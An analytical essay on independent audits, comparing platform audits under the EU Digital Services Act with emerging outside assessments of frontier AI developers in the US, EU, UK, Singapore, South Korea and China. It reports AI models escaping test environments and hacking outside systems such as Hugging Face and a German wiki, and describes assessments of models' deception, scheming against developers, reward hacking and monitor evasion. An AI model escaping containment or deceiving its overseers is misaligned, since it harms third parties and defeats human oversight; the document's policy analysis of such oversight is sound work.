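Albert thinks that in replacing FTI with BDO, X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinions. The circumstances fit this view. X had rejected FTI's most serious criticisms, and BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold opinions during investigations. Only two of the 19 services changed auditors after the first round.

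This is still an inference about motive. X gave no reason for the change in its published reply to BDO's audit (X, 2025). It might have wanted a lower price or a better-known firm, or FTI might not have wanted the work again. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. AliExpress, the other service that switched, seems to have moved from KPMG to FTI, since Zornetta cites FTI as the auditor in its December 2025 report.

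EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the same coalition as BDO, so X would probably have got similar disclaimers from any of the firms that dominate this market. Its choice of BDO is therefore weak evidence that it was shopping for an auditor that would issue them, but its decision to drop FTI is more suspicious.

X benefited from the change of auditor, whatever its reasons for making it. BDO's overall opinion was formally negative because of the missing conclusions, but BDO added that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". X repeated this in its reply and stressed that the missing conclusions were beyond its control. The new audit did not repeat the previous year's criticism of X's risk management, although X had declined to act on it.

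### May an auditor stay silent during an investigation?

BDO was following an established practice. In the first round, auditors withheld 53 conclusions at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of investigations, according to Zornetta's figures. The European Contact Group argues, according to Albert, that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear professional or legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

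Holznagel argues that these disclaimers have no legal basis. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for duties under investigation. Confidential evidence could justify removing passages from the public version of a report, but not skipping the audit. A platform's refusal to cooperate might excuse an auditor, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Companies have only limited protection against self-incrimination, and the auditors had not cited it.

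The auditors have some support in the Commission's regulation, which expects that an auditor will sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance. BDO relied on that provision. The dispute is about whether an open investigation leaves an auditor with too little evidence. An investigation makes a hidden breach more likely, but an auditor can still examine a platform's risk assessment without the Commission's file, as FTI did, and mention the investigation as a reason for caution. The regulation also requires further tests where an auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. If an investigation is grounds for such doubts, as Holznagel would argue, it should lead to more testing.

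Auditors' fear of being contradicted by the regulator has some basis. In the ad archive section of its decision against X, the European Commission (2026) had to answer a claim by X about the independent audit's conclusions. X had presumably pointed out that FTI had passed the archive. BDO avoided the embarrassment of such a contradiction by saying nothing.

### Why investigations led auditors to say less

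In a sense, stronger enforcement made auditors more careful, as it is supposed to. EY reached a conclusion on every applicable duty at YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest, but withheld 14 conclusions each at Facebook and Instagram, which the Commission was investigating. EY gave the investigations as its reason.

An investigation should discourage false passes, but it also gives auditors a much stronger incentive to give no opinion. The Commission may prove an auditor wrong if it passes the platform, while a fail gives the Commission evidence against a client that could face an enormous fine. A disclaimer avoids both problems, and the client is unlikely to complain. Nobody has yet penalised an auditor for disclaiming, whereas PCAOB inspectors can fault a financial auditor for doing too little work.

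FTI audited X while the same investigation was under way and still gave its conclusions, so an open investigation does not force auditors to withhold theirs. Whether they do so depends in large part on professional custom, which a regulator could change. The Commission could tell auditors that an open investigation is not a sufficient reason to stop testing, or require them to publish their test results even when they withhold a conclusion. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the issue by December 2025.

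During an investigation, users and researchers lose an outside opinion on the duties that most concern the regulator. The Commission itself arguably loses little, since it has its own investigators and needs auditors most where it isn't investigating. But investigations have been slow, which prolongs the gap for everyone else. KPMG counted 15 by the end of 2025, of which three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. Albert warns that the gap could last through years of appeals if auditors apply the same reasoning there.

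This evidence concerns enforcement against the audited party. It doesn't show that oversight of auditors would have the same effect, and inspectors who penalised auditors for unjustified disclaimers might well have the opposite effect.

### Better results in the second round, with gaps

The second round of audits, published in late 2025, seems to show platforms improving. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, found that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Auditors could still be critical, as the share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on whether platforms promptly told people what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to appeal.

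But KPMG's percentages for positive, commented and negative conclusions add up to 100%, so they leave out disclaimers, where the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with a disclaimer, the average improves even if the platform has changed nothing. X contributed to the improvement in this way. On the main risk-management duties, auditors reached no conclusion for about one in six services.

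Wikipedia's results are another reason to be cautious about trends. It had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second, with the same auditor. KPMG's counting method may explain part of the change, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the Act and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty within the article. Even so, the change suggests that results depend heavily on how an auditor reads the rules that year.

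### The fine on X and what followed

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its ad archive and researchers' access to data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m* (2026). The Commission based the decision on its own findings and fined only X. The case showed that the Commission punishes platforms, but it gave no evidence that the Commission punishes auditors for passing them.

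The European Commission nevertheless turned to an auditor again. It accepted a plan under which X will improve the ad archive's search tools, screen researchers faster and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data using automated tools, and an independent external audit will assess these changes. Under Article 75 of the DSA, such a plan must name the auditor and describe its methods, and the Commission decides whether the plan is adequate. X still pays the auditor, but can't choose or replace it as freely as it did for its yearly audits. The auditor also has specific promises to check and no longer needs to guess what the Commission thinks of the ad archive.

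The yearly audits due for publication around November 2026 will help show whether the Commission's silence on disclaimers was the only obstacle. If it was, BDO or its successor should now be willing to give conclusions on the duties that the Commission has already ruled on. If the auditor withholds them because of X's court challenge, even a finished investigation will not have been enough to obtain them.

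## Outside audits of frontier AI developers in the United States and the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to commission an audit, but frontier AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders could examine their models. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and some of Anthropic's had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The American government responded with voluntary promises. The European Commission had just gained legal powers over such models under the AI Act.

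### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. (The White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place.)

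The accord commits each company to four "layers" of control. The company must monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The fourth layer is an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

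The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a weak standard. If a company designs its monitoring to catch only a few kinds of misbehaviour, an auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. EY similarly accepted Meta's own definition of a frequent offender when it audited Facebook.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor a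 month before it has standards to audit against, and its board could review compliance before the auditor has reported.

The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and argued that it is hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who both signed the accord, described it more modestly as a start, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

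The best defence of the accord is probably that Congress had agreed on nothing better. A company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor will be embarrassed if it doesn't. In the simple model above, the promise puts some of the company's reputation at stake, but not the auditor's, and it adds no sanction.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is a problem for a policy that relies on developers to police themselves.

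Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and has a commercial interest in formal standards for it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and a customer might not be able to tell the difference.

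### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, before the December deadline, OpenAI named four outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents this as fulfilling the accord.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | What bears on its independence |
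|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
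| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Takes no payment from OpenAI, which approves the staff it sends |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.)

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, approves of the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. If the reported takeover price of over $5 billion is right, Goodfire gave up a lot of money to stay separate from OpenAI. This is some evidence of independence, but a company that refuses a takeover may still want to please a customer.

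OpenAI's protocols address some of the issues Desai raises, including conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI chose all four assessors, and the prospect of being invited back gives them a reason to be lenient even if they refuse a fee. Transluce, for example, plans to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and it has yet to agree with OpenAI on the broader access this would involve.

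### What an assessor can see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of an outside assessment in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw "chains of thought", the working notes a model writes before it answers. They can also review selected safety tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

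Transluce can ask for more evidence, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is more useful than BDO's disclaimers on X because readers will be able to see who withheld the evidence. It also gives OpenAI a reason to agree to reasonable requests.

The limits on publication may matter more. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could therefore find a serious problem in an unreleased model and publish a reassuring report on the released ones. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them.

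Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and plans two reports. It will examine specific claims, for instance that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls while staff were using them. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

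In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what outsiders are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

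Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

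METR's work at Anthropic, which no law required Anthropic to allow, shows that a voluntary assessment can produce uncomfortable findings. In November METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR describes the speed-up as significant and says the report made people worry that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. But Amodei was already the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, so Anthropic may have minded the report less than another company would have.

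### What American law requires

California and New York have binding laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an outside audit. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their report on each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

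SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If OpenAI promised in its published framework to have an outside organisation assess every major model, and then refused to allow an assessment, California could penalise it for violating the framework. But a developer can avoid this risk by promising little. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may partly compensate for assessors' limited access to staff.

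New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version legislators first passed allowed penalties ten times as large.

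SB 53 and RAISE both dropped audit requirements before becoming law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, and an early draft of RAISE also called for yearly audits. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Other bills would still require outside scrutiny. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would make large developers hire an auditor every year, but it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the session ends in December 2026. A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory, but it expires with the current Congress in January 2027. In September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, while state legislators were concentrating on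 narrower subjects such as chatbots.

Even a mandatory test may accomplish little. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every new frontier model on time.

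### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems that may need assessment by a notified body. Under the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act itself does not require developers to bring in an outside evaluator.

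That commitment is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

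The code also requires developers to tell the Commission's AI Office why they chose their evaluator or why they have none. This should discourage weak excuses, but both exceptions are open to dispute. The first depends largely on the developer's own judgement that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. The second could become important if several developers want the same few evaluators at once.

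Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including source code, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

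An evaluation by experts appointed by the Commission comes closer to Gujarat's reform than anything in the accord or the code. The developer does not choose the experts, and they don't need its goodwill to obtain access. But the Commission can use this power only when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk, so developers will still choose the evaluators in ordinary cases.

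### The reported investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon use its new powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

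The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover such tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into a real company's computers has plainly acted outside the test environment. The developers could reply that they meant to run a simulation, and that an accident is not a real-world test. This would be harder to argue for any model that was already on sale. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, which suggests that the Commission expects some duties to apply well before release.

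The breadth of the exemption will also affect outside evaluation. If it is broad, European law will apply to a model only when the model is close to release, although some of the incidents that alarmed governments happened during internal tests. Transluce's public report has a similar gap because it cannot cover models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code sets reporting deadlines, but not for the kind of incident OpenAI confirmed in September, which involved a German wiki.

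A formal investigation could also make outside evaluators more reluctant to give conclusions, as happened with most platform auditors. But research groups such as METR may feel less bound by the custom of withholding an opinion than accounting firms do.

### How the arrangements compare

The two European arrangements differ from each other about as much as either differs from the American one.

| | White House accord | EU Code of Practice | Evaluation by the Commission |
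|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays it? | Left open, so normally the developer; Transluce takes no fee | Normally the developer | The Commission |
| Who inspects its work? | Nobody | Nobody routinely; the AI Office receives the developer's report | The Commission |
| Who can sue it? | Nobody has a new right to; ordinary contract and negligence law applies | Nobody has a new right to; national law applies | Nobody has a new right to |
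| What access does it get? | Whatever it negotiates | "Adequate" access, in the developer's judgement at first | Whatever the Commission demands, including source code |
| What follows a bad report? | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem | The developer must reconsider the risk, and the Commission may step in | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and possible fines |

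In all three, the consequences fall on the developer, not the auditor. An evaluator that carelessly passes a developer risks its reputation and perhaps a breach-of-contract claim. Outsiders who relied on the report would probably struggle to win damages, especially if it carried a disclaimer like the one in BDO's audit of X.

However, litigation against developers is growing. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer that fears such claims may want a thorough assessment to find problems before they cause harm, but it may also want a lenient one to show to a court.

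### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a more complete system in which auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Testing only the model that customers use could miss a theft of the model or harm from one the company never released.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

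| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
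| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An auditor testing a model for dangerous behaviour might get reassuring results from the version it receives. At AAL-1, it may have to take the company's word that customers use the same version, while at AAL-4 it could rule out a substitution. A favourable conclusion should therefore be much more credible at a higher level, even if the auditors are equally honest.

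Transluce's pilot is probably closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, though it does not fit either level exactly. Transluce's staff see unreleased models and internal records, which is more than most outside evaluators have seen. But they study only one part of OpenAI's safety work, using evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide.

The levels do not measure independence directly, so an auditor with excellent access could still slant its report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but does not choose one in its main recommendations.

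It also proposes an accreditation scheme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialist skills, because an expert in computer security may know little about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could discipline auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues hope that a non-profit could update its rules faster than a government agency.

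Evidence from American inspections of foreign auditors gives some reason to think such a body would improve audits. The recent cuts at the PCAOB show that it would also need secure funding. Because the PCAOB lets companies choose and pay their auditors, copying it would make bad audits more likely to be exposed but would not change what auditors gain from pleasing their clients.

Two of the paper's other recommendations would help here. One is that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on audit quality and publish the results. If those checks repeated some of the auditors' tests, they would work much like Gujarat's backchecks. The other is a limited "safe harbor", or protection from legal action, for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. This could make honest auditors less inclined to disclaim, provided it did not also protect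 careless ones.

Many of the paper's contributors have a stake in the proposal. They include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, which stand to gain work if audits spread but would also come under the new body's supervision.

Some standards are appearing without a regulator. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe the conditions of its pilot. The American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company have combined a traditional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai welcomes this but notes that a better method can't guarantee a good result if the auditors lack skill or independence.

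### Private firms or government inspectors

A government could employ the auditors itself because there are so few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. Governments tended to be more involved where the risks were serious and uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking was costly and a few companies dominated the industry. Advanced AI has most of these features. The researchers propose that public bodies take part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internals, and that supervised private firms handle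 governance reviews, security reviews and tests of the model from the outside.

This would solve part of the problem of sensitive information, since officials can hold security clearances, but it would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, a figure they call a rough approximation. Their study shows how governments have divided the work in other industries but does not measure whether those arrangements produced better audits.

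### Access, standards and expertise before enforcement?

Attention to penalties and supervision is arguably premature. Auditors cannot report what they never see. They also have no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developers, and few people have the skills to develop one. Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest assurance levels not yet feasible, and fines cannot make them feasible by next year.

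DeAngelo's definition of audit quality partly supports this objection. Suppose an auditor has enough access to find 30% of a developer's serious problems and reports 80% of those it finds, or 24% of the total. Enforcement that made it report everything it finds would raise this to 30%. Doubling the share of problems it can find, with the reporting rate still at 80%, would raise it to 48%. These figures are invented, but when auditors see very little, better access will usually help more than stricter enforcement.

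OpenAI's account of what it wants from assessors suggests one way to deal with missing standards. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company describes a "safety claim" as a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and a "safety case" as a structured argument built from such claims. Assessors can then check whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, without a complete theory of what makes a model safe. Specific claims may also make assessors more willing to criticise developers, since platform auditors were more willing to criticise their clients when they could cite a number. But the developer writes the claims, so it can leave out an awkward one unless assessors are free to add their own.

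But enforcement can give auditors access. OpenAI can already let an assessor read its internal messages or interview any employee, but has decided not to. The threat of delisting helped open China's audit files to American inspectors. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model. A company may have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but a regulator can require it to show them to a small team under a confidentiality agreement.

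Enforcement can't easily produce expertise, and it can do harm where the right answer is uncertain, as it did with banks' estimates of loan losses. A regulator that punished AI auditors for every missed danger might get long lists of vague warnings. For now, it would be more sensible to penalise developers that withhold evidence and to inspect auditors for conflicts of interest, invented results and tests they claimed to run but didn't, since neither requires agreement on what a safe model is.

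METR could provide some evidence on how much access matters, because it has assessed Anthropic and is due to assess OpenAI. Anthropic has pledged to give embedded evaluators the employee-level access that OpenAI's assessors lack. If Anthropic gives METR that access, and METR asks both companies the same questions, the reports could show which problems METR found only through wider access. But the reports may also differ because the companies have different problems, so METR would learn more if OpenAI gave it wider access partway through an assessment.

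## Can AI developers choose a lenient place to be audited?

A developer that dislikes the European Commission's new powers might prefer to be examined somewhere with more lenient rules. Choosing a place or legal form for this reason is called regulatory arbitrage, and shipowners have done it for decades. AI developers have fewer opportunities to do it, partly because so few laws require them to be audited.

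A developer can benefit from a lenient place in three situations. The first is if audit duties depend on where the company is based rather than where its customers are, as a ship's main duties depend on the country whose flag it flies. The second is if countries accept one another's certificates, as Spain had to accept the German approval of PIP's implants. The third is if the company can pick its own assessor, as X did when it replaced FTI with BDO. A company can shop for an assessor without crossing a border, though a worldwide market offers more choice.

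### Based in London, trained in Texas, sold in Germany

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in London, trains its models in Texas and sells access to them in Germany. It also sells German banks a product that scores loan applicants.

An AI developer would gain little under the AI Act by moving its offices or servers. Article 2 covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act also covers some systems that run abroad if their output is used in the EU. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

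| Duty or check | What triggers it | Can the developer escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | Only by leaving the EU market |
| EU rules for the loan product | Selling it in the EU | Only by leaving, but the developer assesses the product itself |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Signing the code | Yes, by not signing |
| Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute | The developer's consent | Yes |
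| EU rules for a model used only in London and Texas | In most cases, nothing | Yes |

The developer therefore can't avoid the duties that come with selling in Germany, but these include hardly any outside audits. If it signs the code, it can look for an evaluator in any country, which is a more practical way to get a lenient report than moving its headquarters. It has less choice of assessor for biometric products that need a notified body. Article 39 of the Act admits assessors from outside the EU only if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the same requirements as European ones.

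### Models used only inside the company

Rules tied to sales can miss models that nobody sells. Under a recital of the AI Act (part of its official explanation), a general-purpose model does not count as on the market if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The London developer could use a powerful unreleased model for research with few duties under EU law. It would have a weaker case for this exemption if the model helped to run the service it sells in Germany.

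The Act closes most of this gap for high-risk uses because its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. A German bank that builds its own loan model and never sells it must still follow the rules.

South Korea's law is less clear on the same point. Its definition of "high-impact" AI includes loan assessments, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). But the duties fall on businesses that "provide" AI. At a Seoul seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a lender could claim that it provides only loans and uses AI internally (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Such a lender might not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang did not predict that the argument would succeed, but wanted the government to rule it out.

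California's SB 53 gives more attention to internal use. It requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send summaries to the state. But developers do these assessments themselves, so even this law does not require outside review.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only if developers agree. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British system, including no power to demand access to models and no independent verification of safety claims. The committee also points out that American and Chinese companies, which are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models.

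For AI products in general, the UK government wants to create a profession of AI assessors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve assurance: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying their methods, and accrediting firms. The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, launched in June, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). It has one year to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework and to work out what information assessors need, but Britain is still a long way from being able to strike off a bad AI auditor. The consortium's members include the national accreditation service, UKAS, and the standards body BSI, which sells certification,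 according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

One group of British assessors does have a supervisor. In November 2025 BSI (2025) announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It already had Dutch accreditation for the same work. BSI contrasted itself with a "wild west" of unaccredited competitors, which is a fair worry but also helps BSI sell its services. Certification covers a company's procedures and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe, just as TÜV's approval of PIP's procedures didn't establish that its breast implants were safe.

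Singapore has gone further in checking AI testing firms. On 14 October 2026, its AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, accredited its first five, including PwC Singapore. The foundation evaluates firms' technical competence, track record, capacity and finances, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing.

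The scheme is voluntary, and companies still choose their testers. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes no programme for repeating the testers' work. The foundation charges testing firms nothing, so it doesn't depend on their fees, but it promotes the firms it supervises by introducing them to customers, and it wants the industry to grow. It also expects them to commit to doing business in Singapore, which suggests that finding the best testers isn't its only aim.

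Many of the customers may be foreign. A related Singaporean programme, which pairs companies with independent testers, had covered 30 applications across 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The tests did not replace any duty in other jurisdictions, so this is not evidence that developers were seeking more lenient audits.

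### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests the law may reach further than EU law, because a company could affect the market without selling anything there.

The Act relies mainly on companies to assess themselves. They decide whether their AI is high-impact and may ask the science ministry to confirm their decision. Developers of the largest models, trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, may have to manage safety risks and report to the ministry. Outside certification is voluntary, according to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*.

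Developers have little reason to avoid South Korea's enforcement regime. The ministry can inspect companies and order them to stop a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if, for example, they earn more than 10 billion won a year from AI services, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.3% of its AI revenue. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

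China is stricter about what reaches the public. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provider can assess itself or hire an outside body. A 2024 official technical document requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. Officials then review the file and can question the model themselves, so China comes closer than the other three to backchecking the assessor.

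China's tests, however, cover not only discrimination and privacy but also political content that the state forbids, so a foreign government would have little reason to accept a pass even if it trusted the testers. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so internal models fall outside the rules here too.

| Country | Who assesses? | Who checks the assessor? | Do other countries recognise the result? |
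|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Firms the company hires; the AI Security Institute, by agreement | UKAS, for accredited certifiers; otherwise nobody routinely | Accredited ISO certificates have some standing abroad, but replace no foreign AI audit |
| Singapore | Testers the company hires | The AI Verify Foundation, at accreditation and yearly renewal | No formal recognition |
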